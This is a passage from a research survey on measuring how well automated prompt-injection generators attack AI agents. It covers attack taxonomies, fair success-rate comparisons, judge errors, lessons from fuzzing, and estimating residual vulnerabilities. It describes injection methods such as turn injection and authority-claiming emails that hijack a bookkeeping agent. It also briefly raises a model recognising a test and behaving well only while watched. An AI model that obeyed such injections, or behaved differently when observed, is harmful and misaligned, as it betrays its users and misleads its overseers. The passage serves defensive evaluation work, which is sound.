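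None of these checks shows that PIAtlas divides techniques in the right places. Damianakis and Psounis derived the categories by judgment and haven't run AutoPI with anyone else's list. The most useful test would be to train an agent to resist one technique and see whether another still works on it. If so, the two would be separate vulnerabilities, like two bugs that need two repairs. Damianakis and Psounis did not train an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so it is still a reasonable guess that its wider coverage has practical value.

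Coverage also becomes harder to measure as models improve. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's widest search succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, and the static attack alone succeeded in four. The search's count of nine covered techniques is therefore based on only a few successes.

### Counting consequences and places as well

PIAtlas covers how an injection is written, but a developer also needs to know what the agent can be made to do and where the attacker's text can enter. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts a vulnerability as a distinct combination of consequence, method and environment with at least one successful test. An email that claims authority and gets the bookkeeper's agent to forward bank correspondence would be one combination. The same claim in a calendar entry would be a second, and an email that gets the agent to delete invoices would be a third.

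ASPIRE, a system from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, chooses these combinations itself. It examines the agent's tools and builds a graph of possible routes from outside content to harmful actions. One language model, called Explore, proposes tests of unconfirmed consequences and routes. Another, called Exploit, repairs tests that nearly worked and extends those that succeeded. After each test, ASPIRE updates the graph with how far the injection got.

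The researchers ran each part alone, with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the agent's model.

| Version | Tests that succeeded | Unique combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A tester comparing success rates would choose Exploit over Explore, although Explore found more than three times as many combinations. The success rate covers only the tests that ASPIRE chose to run, so a version that stays close to what already works will tend to score well. The contrast is partly a result of the setup, because Exploit on its own could use only the candidates from the initial study of the tools. The two columns may also cover different data, because the 52.4% is for AgentDojo, while the 96 combinations appear to include AgentDyn.

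The number of combinations depends on how finely the researchers divide each part. ASPIRE's 96 combinations involve 43 consequences and 40 environments but only six methods, so they differ mostly in what happens and where the text enters. AutoPI uses 34 techniques, but the benchmark fixes the consequences and entry points. ASPIRE's 96 and AutoPI's 31 therefore measure different things, and neither is a count of faults in code.

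The choice of unit can even change which defence looks best. The ASPIRE researchers repeated their tests with three defences in place.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Unique combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |

PIGuard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most combinations, 18 against PIGuard's 12. On AgentDojo, MELON hardly changed the success rate. All six attack methods still worked at least once under every defence, so a developer who counted only the methods that worked would have seen no improvement from any defence.

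## When is a comparison between two attack generators fair?

Suppose a developer wants to buy an attack generator to test the bookkeeper's agent. The maker of generator A reports an ASR of 60%, and the maker of generator B reports 30%. A may be the better generator, but its ASR could also be higher because it had 100 attempts at each scenario while B had one, or because its attacks were scored by a judge model that often mistakes failures for successes.

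### What the two numbers measure

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published ASR comparisons have problems like these. They treat an ASR like the survival rate in a medical trial, which matters to doctors because it estimates how likely patients in general are to survive. An ASR likewise estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack will succeed under certain conditions.

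They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be comparable. A trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, is that each attack success rate must accurately measure its underlying probability.

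A 2023 paper on jailbreaks compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, a method that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. The paper reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation on a Llama 2 model. But the GCG result used one response per request, while the Generation Exploitation result used 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

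Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well it works to repeat a request unchanged. They took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sampled 50 responses to each from a small Llama 2 model, at a setting that makes its output very random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had a reported success rate of 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate. But if a generator's success is measured within k attempts, the baseline needs k attempts too.

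For agents, conceptual coherence requires both generators to attack the same model with the same tools and defences, pursue the same injection tasks, and control the same parts of the data. The tester must also use the same definition of an attempt and the same rule for when a scenario counts as broken. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with human testers is hard to interpret partly because the human figure is probably an average over individual attacks. Using the same benchmark doesn't guarantee the same scenarios, since one recent test used 40 AgentDojo scenarios and another used 949.

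The tasks must also represent the harm the tester cares about. In the study of 17 jailbreak methods, one supposedly harmful request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A benchmark for agents can have the same problem if it weights sending an innocuous email to a stranger the same as stealing a customer database.

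### How repeated attempts change the result

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the formula gives 2% for one attempt, 18.3% for ten and 86.7% for a hundred. But it applies only if every scenario is equally easy to break, and scenarios of varying difficulty can also average 2% per attempt.

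| How the average of 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario breaks in 2% of attempts | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
| One scenario in ten breaks in 20% of attempts, the rest never | 2% | 8.9% | 10% |
| One scenario in fifty always breaks, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they made a model's output more random. Over most of the range, the average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose. More requests had gone from practically no chance of success per response to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 much more likely.

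*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. CAISI chose five injection tasks in an extended version of AgentDojo, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting files for ransom. Against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25.

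Repeating the same attacks for 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If only an adaptive generator had been given 25 attempts, this rise would have looked like a benefit of adaptation. Some tasks must have been much harder than others, because an independent 57% chance on every attempt would have brought the average to almost 100%. The model is old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

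An adaptive generator's later attempts also depend on its earlier ones. They may succeed more often because the generator has learned something, or less often because it keeps varying an idea that doesn't work. Outside a test, a failed attempt may alert someone, so a real attacker might not get a hundred tries.

### Equal attempts, equal tokens or equal cost

Two attack generators given the same number of attempts may use very different amounts of computing, because one may write an injection with a single call to a small model while another makes several long calls to a large one. Damianakis and Psounis therefore set budgets in their main comparison by computing use, measured in GPU-seconds (seconds of work by one graphics processor). An attempt took 0.6 GPU-seconds for AutoPI and 14.4 for PIMiner, not counting PIMiner's training, so equal numbers of attempts would have given PIMiner 24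 times as much computing.

Ma and colleagues limited each of four rival methods to the number of agent runs that AutoDojo uses in its six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 52.4% and the best rival's was 23.1%. This limit makes sense if running the agent is the main expense, but it leaves an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with very little to learn from. It also ignores the cost of the frontier model that writes AutoDojo's injections. AutoDojo also benefited from two of the rival methods, RL-Hammer and TopicAttack, because its starting injections include some of theirs.

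Counting tokens reflects some differences that counting attempts misses, such as prompt length. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran each jailbreak method with the settings from its original paper and plotted ASR against the average number of tokens per query. PAIR had a high ASR but needed far more tokens than some methods with competitive results. However, two methods that use the same number of tokens can still differ greatly in cost, because a token from a large model costs much more than one from a small model.

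Measuring the effort an attack takes can also reveal an effect that isn't visible in ASR. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, tested several models with a genetic search of up to 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table shows three versions of Qwen3.6-27B, with averages taken over the successful searches.

| Defence | ASR | Attempts per successful search | Cost per successful search |
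|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3% | 26 | $0.88 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 109 | $5.92 |
| SecPO | 8.8% | 227 | $34.90 |

Meta-SecAlign barely changed the ASR, but it made successful attacks nearly seven times as expensive, which might deter an attacker with a small budget.

The averages leave out failed searches, so they understate how many attempts an attacker would need. With SecPO, the search broke seven of the 80 scenarios. If it used all 800 attempts on each of the other 73, it made about 8,600 attempts for every scenario it broke, far more than the average of 227.

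A trained attacker also uses compute before its first attempt. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that Climbing the Hill needed at least 78 GPU-hours of training. They spread this over nearly 100,000 attempts, which adds 2.9 GPU-seconds to each. For a developer who made only 2,000 attempts, training would add about 140 GPU-seconds to each. Someone who downloads a finished attacker uses no compute to train it, while a developer who trains one for a single agent uses the full amount, so it is best to report compute both with and without training.

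### Errors in the success check

Suppose the true success rate of an attack is α. A judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly accepts a share FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In one of their examples, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and rates of 76% and 16% on the second. Knowing that a judge is 80% accurate on both systems therefore isn't enough to trust the comparison.

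A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both generators, because the judge may make more mistakes on one generator's attacks than on the other's. A generator that writes gibberish may cause strange replies that the judge mistakes for successes, while one that writes ordinary emails may not. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

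If the tester knows both error rates, she can solve the equation for α:

α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction works only if she has measured the error rates separately for each generator and each agent. Repeated attempts also multiply false alarms. If no attack works but the judge wrongly marks a random 1% of attempts as successful, about 63% of scenarios will appear to have been attacked successfully after 100 attempts each. Programs that check the state of a simulated workplace avoid many of these errors, but they can have bugs too. CAISI had to fix several in AgentDojo's scenarios before using them.

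### Standards from fuzzing

Researchers who test ordinary software faced similar problems years earlier. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on fuzzers and found a problem with every evaluation. It then compared the fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a version that Böhme and colleagues built to favour rare paths through the code.

Comparing a single run of each generator can give the wrong result by chance. On the program nm, one run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast.

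The result also depended on the length of the test. In another experiment on nm, AFLFast was ahead after six hours, but AFL was ahead after 24 hours. Both differences were statistically significant.

The starting input also made a large difference. AFLFast found nearly three times as many crashes as AFL when both started from an empty file, but almost the same number when both started from a small valid one. Similarly, the version of AutoPI that rewrites a fixed template broke more scenarios on AgentDojo than the version that searches widely. On IPI Arena, where the unaltered template never works, the wide search broke 14 of 41 scenarios and the rewriting version broke 11.

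Most of the standards that Klees and colleagues proposed can be adapted to attack generators.

| Standard for fuzzers | Equivalent for attack generators |
|---|---|
| Compare with a relevant baseline | Include a generator that makes equally many attempts without feedback |
| Run each fuzzer many times and use a statistical test | Repeat the whole search, and retrain any trained attacker |
| Run for at least 24 hours and plot the results over time | Report ASR at several budgets |
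| Try several starting inputs and describe them | Try several starting templates and say where they came from |
| Use a varied set of programs | Use several models, defences and kinds of work |
| Count distinct bugs | Count distinct weaknesses as well as successful injections |

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, reviewed 150 later papers and found that researchers often ignored published advice on statistical tests. Klees and colleagues had used 30 runs, but later researchers used between three and 20. Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully support the papers' claims.

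### How much could be chance?

A generator that breaks 20 of 40 scenarios has an ASR of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Making 200 attempts at each scenario gives 8,000 attempts but still only 40 scenarios, so the tester learns little more about how the generator would do on others. Scenarios can also be related. AgentDojo combines a limited number of user tasks and injection tasks, so one unusually easy injection task can affect dozens of scenarios. An interval calculated as if the scenarios were independent will be too narrow.

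When two generators attack the same scenarios, the scenarios that only one of them breaks are the most informative. Suppose that generator A alone breaks nine of 40 scenarios and generator B alone breaks three. A's attack success rate is then 15 percentage points higher. But if the generators were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time.

A generator may also have been built using some of the scenarios it is tested on. PIMiner built its strategy library using 20 of IPI Arena's 41 scenarios. Over all 41, PIMiner broke 16 and AutoPI's widest search broke 14. On the 21 scenarios PIMiner had not used, it broke 9 and AutoPI broke 10. These differences are too small to show which generator is better, but they do show that including scenarios a generator has already used can easily change the ranking.

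CAISI's evaluation is a clearer example of a test on new tasks. Its researchers and the UK AI Security Institute developed attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's email and calendar workplace, then tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so they did not rely only on details of the original tasks.

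### Live attacks and frozen attacks

In a live test, every attempt goes to the defended agent, and the scenario counts as broken if any attempt works. In a frozen test, the generator searches against the defended agent first. The tester then takes the best injection and runs it again, without changing it, to get the score.

Live and frozen tests can give very different results. If an injection works 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times will almost certainly succeed at least once, but a single replay will probably fail. A live test is better for finding out whether a persistent attacker could succeed, while a frozen test shows how reliable the finished injection is.

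The agent an attack was made for also matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat robust models in IPI Arena were particularly likely to work on weaker models, but not the reverse. Replaying attacks made for a weak agent could therefore make a stronger one look safer than it is.

*APEX* (2026) avoids this problem by optimising attacks separately against each defence before freezing them. The APEX defence uses the user's request to determine which actions are allowed, before the agent reads any outside content. It then checks every action against that list, and also plants marked values to detect when the agent uses information it shouldn't. For one test, the paper adapted AutoDojo to 400 cases from another benchmark, in which an injection is meant to make the agent call a malicious tool.

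| Defence | ASR of the original attack | ASR after optimising and freezing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.00% | 86.25% |
| MELON | 12.50% | 29.50% |
| CaMeL | 10.75% | 26.25% |
| APEX | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Optimising attacks for each defence is fairer than replaying one set of attacks on all of them, but the search was weak. It generated at most four new candidates per case and ranked them first by whether the agent completed the user's task, then by whether the attack worked. An injection that hijacked the agent but interrupted the user's task would rank below a failed injection that let the agent complete it. The researchers also used the same cases for optimisation and scoring.

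Zero successes in 400 independent cases would normally rule out a true success rate above about 0.75%, but only for attacks from this search, and a longer search might do better. The test's design also helps explain the zero, because the user's task never requires the malicious tool and APEX can reject the call however the injection is worded. Attacks that misuse a tool the user does need would be a harder test. AgentDojo has many of these. The *APEX* researchers tried AutoDojo there but left out the results because the optimised attacks were hardly better than the original ones.

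### Separating adaptation from access to the tools

A generator that adapts and can read the tools' code may beat one with neither advantage, but that result wouldn't show which advantage mattered. To find out, a tester needs four versions of the same generator: one with both advantages, one with neither, and one for each advantage alone. This table uses invented figures to show how many of 100 scenarios each version breaks.

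| | No access to the tools | Access to tool schemas and code |
|---|---|---|
| Writes all attacks in advance | 20 | 30 |
| Revises attacks after each response | 45 | 70 |

In this example, access adds 10 scenarios without adaptation and 25 with it. Adaptation adds 25 without access and 40 with it. Together they add 50, which is 15 more than the sum of their separate effects. Running only the weakest and strongest versions would reveal the gain of 50, but not how much of it came from access, adaptation or the combination of the two.

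All four versions should use the same attacker model, scenarios and success check. They should also use the same amount of computation, including what is used to read the code, so a version with access may get fewer attempts. The versions that write their attacks in advance should make as many varied attempts as this limit allows, since comparing a long search with a single template would again confuse the effect of adapting with the effect of making more attempts. The tester should repeat the whole experiment several times, on scenarios that weren't used to develop the generator.

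Tool traces need separate treatment because the trace of an attacked run is feedback, which a generator that writes all its attacks in advance can't use. The tester could give both versions with access some traces of ordinary runs, then add a fifth version that adapts and also sees the traces of its own attacks.

None of the studies described so far ran all four versions. Several varied one of the two factors, or something close to it.

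| Study | What it varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGrey's ablation | Feedback from tool traces | A version that writes attacks in advance |
| GPT-Red paper (Wallace and colleagues) | Independent or connected attempts, with equal queries | Access to tools, and planted text |
| MELON test (Nasr and colleagues) | Information about the defence | Access to tools, and a version without feedback |
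| AutoDojo (Ma and colleagues) | Number of rounds and amount of feedback | Access to tools |
| TAP and GCG (Hofer and colleagues) | Access to the model's weights, along with the search method | Access to tool code |
| ChainFuzzer (Wu and colleagues) | Revision of requests using traces | Versions without access to the code |

VeriGrey comes closest to a fair comparison for injections, since its versions with and without tool feedback had the same limit on agent runs. ChainFuzzer comes closest for flaws in code, since it had access to the code both with and without its revision stage, and it confirmed far more vulnerabilities when it revised its requests. But removing the revision stage also removed the agent runs that stage uses, so some of the difference may come from the number of tries.

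Together, these results still can't fill in the four cells, because the studies tested different agents for different kinds of weakness. For injections, the most useful generator to add may be one that reads the tool schemas and code but writes all its attacks in advance. If it did nearly as well as the generator that also adapts, a developer could find most of the same weaknesses without a long search.

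## What evidence would show that fewer vulnerabilities remain undetected?

Suppose the developer of the bookkeeper's agent runs the four-version test and chooses the generator that does best. She repairs every weakness it finds, then runs the generator again, and nearly every attack fails. She still doesn't know how many residual vulnerabilities the agent has, meaning weaknesses that remain after testing and repair. The attacks may be failing because few weaknesses remain, or because those that remain are of kinds the generator can't find.

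### A low success rate describes the attacks tried

A weakness that no attack targeted has no effect on the ASR. The 0.05% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, covers only GPT-Red's direct injections. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the common robustness tests, so a near-zero ASR on one of those tests no longer shows which of two good models is more robust.

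Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which an agent holds out against the best attacker who may use only class c of techniques. If a test covers a set S of classes, out of the full set C, then

min_(c ∈ S) R_c ≥ min_(c ∈ C) R_c

The left side is the agent's worst result in the test, and the right side is its worst result against any class. A test that leaves out the agent's weakest class can make the agent look safer than it is.

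The main example comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of a set of tool-use scenarios when a general adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each. It survived in only 36% of the same scenarios when the attacker had to use turn injection, which disguises planted text as a separate turn in the conversation.

The attacker restricted to turn injection broke 64% of the scenarios and the general attacker broke 40%, so at least 24% withstood the general attacker but not turn injection. A general search probably spreads its attempts over many techniques and gives up on some too early. A developer who had only the general attacker's result would have thought the model much safer than it was. Another technique might break even more scenarios, so the 36% that withstood turn injection may not all be secure.

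### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of no success in 300 attempts is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So if a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 1%. For n attempts with no success, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts.

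A bound of 1% may not be reassuring. An attacker who emails a thousand inboxes could still expect up to ten successes.

It takes more tests to show that a repair has reduced the success rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result, one with no successful attacks, should shift the odds from a higher success rate towards one half as large. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean tests shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of ten. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean tests shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not shift the odds by a factor of two.

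These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but attempts from attack generators rarely are. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of 30 tries at each of ten scenarios, and each scenario either always breaks or never does. The tester then has only ten independent results, and the upper bound on the share of breakable scenarios is 26%.

The attempts of an iterative-adaptive generator don't share a single value of p either. If the generator was still improving when the tester stopped it, the next attempt might have had a much better chance of success than the first 300. Kaur also raises the possibility that a model might recognise the test and behave well throughout. Every result would then depend on that one decision, and more attempts would add little evidence.

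The value of a failed attack also depends on how often it would have failed against a secure agent. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. If a tester initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, one failed campaign should lower the tester's estimate of the chance that it is weak from 50% to 10%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of strong agents, the same failure should lower the estimate only to 40%. The ASR against weak agents is 90% in both cases, so the tester can't tell from it which campaign is more informative.

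### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Suppose instead that some attacks do succeed. The developer runs 1,000 tests, sorts the failures by kind, and finds eight kinds that each appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 8 / 1,000 = 0.8%

At that rate, she should expect to run about 125 more tests before seeing anything new. She nearly missed the kinds she saw only once, so if there are many of those, she probably missed others. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method improves most on simple observed frequencies when the items are rare, so it suits a search for unusual failures.

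The 0.8% is a probability and doesn't show how many unseen kinds remain or how much damage they could do. One unseen kind that turns up in 0.8% of tests would give the same figure as 800 that each turn up in 0.001%.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the estimate to software testing, which it treats like an ecologist's search for new species. Each test input is a sample, and each kind of program behaviour is a species. If no test has exposed an error so far, the chance of seeing a new species is an upper bound on the remaining risk within the fuzzer's search space, because an input that exposed an error would also reveal a new species.

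A tester could try the same approach with an agent by treating each sequence of tool calls as a species. But the bound holds only if every failure shows up as a new sequence, and a bug inside a tool, such as the unchecked attachment name, may occur in a sequence the tester has already seen.

The estimate also assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) sets out. The choice of distribution matters when a generator has mode collapse and keeps repeating a few techniques. If it succeeded 600 times with one technique and 400 times with another, no technique appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Zero may well be right for the generator's next email, but a person with a different idea might succeed on the first try. Pooling several generators helps only a little if they share an attacker model or a strategy library.

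In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) describe a further problem, adaptive bias, which arises when a test generator learns as it runs. A coverage-guided fuzzer becomes more likely to find certain errors as it collects better inputs, so its early results don't reliably predict what it will find next. They found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially underestimate the residual risk. An engineer who relied on one might have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk she thought she had already reached.

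An attack generator could behave the same way, failing many times in a row until it finds an injection that gets the agent to start on the attacker's task. A tester can avoid much of the bias by switching off the generator's learning and then drawing a fresh batch of attacks from it. The estimate then applies only to that version of the generator.

AutoPI's search stops at the first success in each scenario, so its successes aren't a random sample. Its labelled techniques would be a natural choice of species for a species-richness estimate of how many remain undetected, but the number that appeared only once would partly reflect the order of the search.

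### Estimating the total from two testers

Two testers can estimate the number of flaws from how much their findings overlap. Suppose one finds 30 flaws in the agent and its tools, the other finds 20, and 12 are the same. The second tester found 12 of the first tester's 30, or 40%. If she also found 40% of all the flaws, her 20 imply a total of

N = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together they have found 38 different flaws, which leaves about 12 undetected. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals by marking one catch and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a common variant by Chapman, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. Here the estimate is (31 × 21) / 13 − 1, or about 49 flaws in total. The same paper credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method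 to software inspection, where each inspector's list of defects counts as one catch.

Shared methods make the estimate too low. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, but both testers use techniques that can reach only 50 of them. If each finds flaws at random among those 50, the expected overlap is still 12 and the estimate is still 50, which misses the other 50 flaws. If the testers divide the work, with one reading tool code and the other planting messages, the overlap shrinks and the estimate becomes too high. Testers who learn from each other can make the estimate too low by copying one another's successes, or too high by avoiding repeats.

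Failing to match two reports of the same flaw inflates the estimate. If the testers recognise only nine of their 12 shared flaws, it rises from 50 to 67. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem, because they sometimes misread a sample and count a new animal, a "ghost" that nobody ever catches again. False alarms also inflate the estimate. Testers would need to sort ChainFuzzer's findings by repair before using them in such a calculation.

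Two published comparisons contain enough numbers to try the method. In Zha and colleagues' test of scanners for MCP servers, a language model alone found 58 single-tool flaws and SCAN-MCP found 105, including 14 that both found. The estimated total is 58 × 105 / 14 = 435. The two scanners found 149 between them, so nearly 300 would remain undetected. This estimate is probably too high if the scanners tend to find different types of flaw.

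The other comparison errs in the opposite direction. On IPI Arena's 41 scenarios, one version of AutoPI broke 14 and another broke 11. Damianakis and Psounis report that the two together broke 16, so they had nine in common. That gives an estimated total of 14 × 11 / 9, or about 17 breakable scenarios, so only one should have remained undetected.

But PIMiner, which searches differently, must have broken at least two scenarios that neither version of AutoPI had. It broke 16 in all, and at most 12 of them were among the 14 that AutoPI's wider search had broken. With so few scenarios, the shortfall could be chance, but it is to be expected when two searches use the same attacker model and the same judge.

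Researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to language models, mostly for related problems. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses it on synthetic data to estimate how many of an agent's actions are missing from the logs. On that data, the method fails when the logs depend on each other, and it undercounts when some actions are harder to record than others. The paper also cites VSAT, which uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. A developer would want a similar estimate for an agent's tools. The method would be harder to apply to injections, because testers would first have to agree on when two injections exploit the same weakness.

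### Flaws planted in advance

A tester can avoid relying on overlap by planting a known number of flaws. Suppose she hides 20 flaws in a private copy of the agent. Other testers, who don't know what she planted, find 15 of them and 30 real flaws. If they found the same share of the real flaws as of the planted ones, three-quarters, then there are 40 real flaws in total and ten remain undetected.

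She might remove a tool's check on attachment names, or train a copy of the model to obey one particular kind of planted text. She could also use the copy to estimate one of the probabilities in Kaur's calculation, how often a campaign succeeds against an agent with a known weakness. She could estimate the other by running the same campaign against a copy without that weakness.

The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted flaws resemble real ones. People plant flaws they can think of, and testers are likely to look for the same ones, so the share of planted flaws they find will probably be higher than the share of real flaws they find. Planting flaws also provides no information about kinds of weakness that nobody has thought of.

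*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files containing one, three, five or nine known vulnerabilities. Because the total was known, the paper could measure the share each model found. The table gives this share for three of the models on files written in C.

| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 55% | 44% | 39% |
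| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |

All three models found a smaller share of the flaws when there were more to find, as if they stopped looking after a few. They raised almost no false alarms, so a developer who checked their reports might have assumed the lists were complete. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are surely out of date. But the experiment is still a reason to plant several flaws in each file, because Llama-3.3-70B would have looked nearly perfect in a test with only one per file.

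None of the agent studies described so far hid flaws in a working agent and then measured how many an attack generator found. VIPER-MCP's test on servers with known flaws comes closest, but VIPER-MCP had discovered about half of those flaws itself. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't provide this measurement either, because they specify the attacker's goal but nobody knows in advance in which scenarios an attack can succeed.

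### Independent testers

If a second, independent team makes a serious attempt and finds very few flaws that the first team missed, that is some evidence that few remain that its methods could find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against concluding more than this from a clean result, because red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. It adds that the team's composition, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can change what it finds.

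Independence in this sense depends more on the testers' methods than on who employs them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card describes manual red teaming by specialist teams outside the group that developed the model. This separation should reduce conflicts of interest, but it does less to reduce blind spots if both groups have read the same papers and use the same attack generators. An outside company that licenses the developer's own generator might find almost nothing new, despite being formally independent.

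There is good evidence that different methods find different flaws in code. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared language models with Snyk Code, a conventional analysis program, on JavaScript. In one configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 found all the command injection flaws that Snyk Code had reported, but only half of the path traversal flaws and 8% of the resource limit problems. It found none of the problems in four other categories.

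In the bookkeeper's agent, such a reviewer would probably catch the PDF converter's use of the shell but might miss the unchecked attachment name, which is a path traversal flaw. The comparison can't show how many flaws both methods missed. It used Snyk Code's findings as the reference list, so Snyk Code scored 100% by definition.

Agent researchers have brought in outside testers many times, most visibly for IPI Arena. A large crowd is a good source of new ideas, but it is harder to use for estimating how many vulnerabilities remain undetected, because participants choose which scenarios to attack and many will start with well-known techniques. An estimate would need a record of which kinds of weakness each person looked for and found, including failed searches.

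### Repair followed by a new kind of attack

A developer who repairs a weakness and reruns the old attacks learns only whether the repair stops those attacks. To learn whether it stops others, she needs to test it with kinds of attack that weren't used to make the repair. PIPETTE's hardened agents went through a test like this, and OpenAI kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks out of GPT-5.6's training for the same purpose. Neither team then ran the harder test of training a new attacker against the repaired agent.

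Fixing one weakness can also make another worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. When Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the conversation. A retest that placed attacks only in tool results would have shown the improvement but missed the increased vulnerability to pasted text.

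Testing a repair with different attacks is not enough unless someone adapts them to the repair. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an undefended agent running Qwen3.6-35B and replayed them unchanged, once against each of three defences. On the 351 scenarios that all three defences support, 7.7% of the injections still worked against Progent, 2.6% against DRIFT and 8.3% against ROPE. Damianakis and Psounis treat these figures as lower bounds on an adaptive attacker's success. With the defences in place, the share of user tasks the agent completed also fell by 18 to 32 percentage points, so some injections may have failed because the agent was getting less done.

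Adapting doesn't always help the attacker. SecurityWeek reported that adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on injections from its automated red-teaming system. A sensible retest of such a model would include the old static attacks, adaptive versions of them, and a class of attacks left out of the training.

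The same approach works for tools. A developer who adds a check to the code should look for other ways past it, not just confirm that it rejects the original input. Shi and colleagues, for example, describe a web-page tool whose first check proved insufficient.

Such a retest can show that a repair stops more than the attacks it was based on, but not how many other weaknesses remain, because the tester still decides what counts as a new kind of attack. If the new attacks differ from the old ones only in wording, the agent may resist them because its training covered the same technique. If they differ greatly and fail, they may never have worked on the original agent either, so the tester should run them on both versions.

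### Discoveries after release

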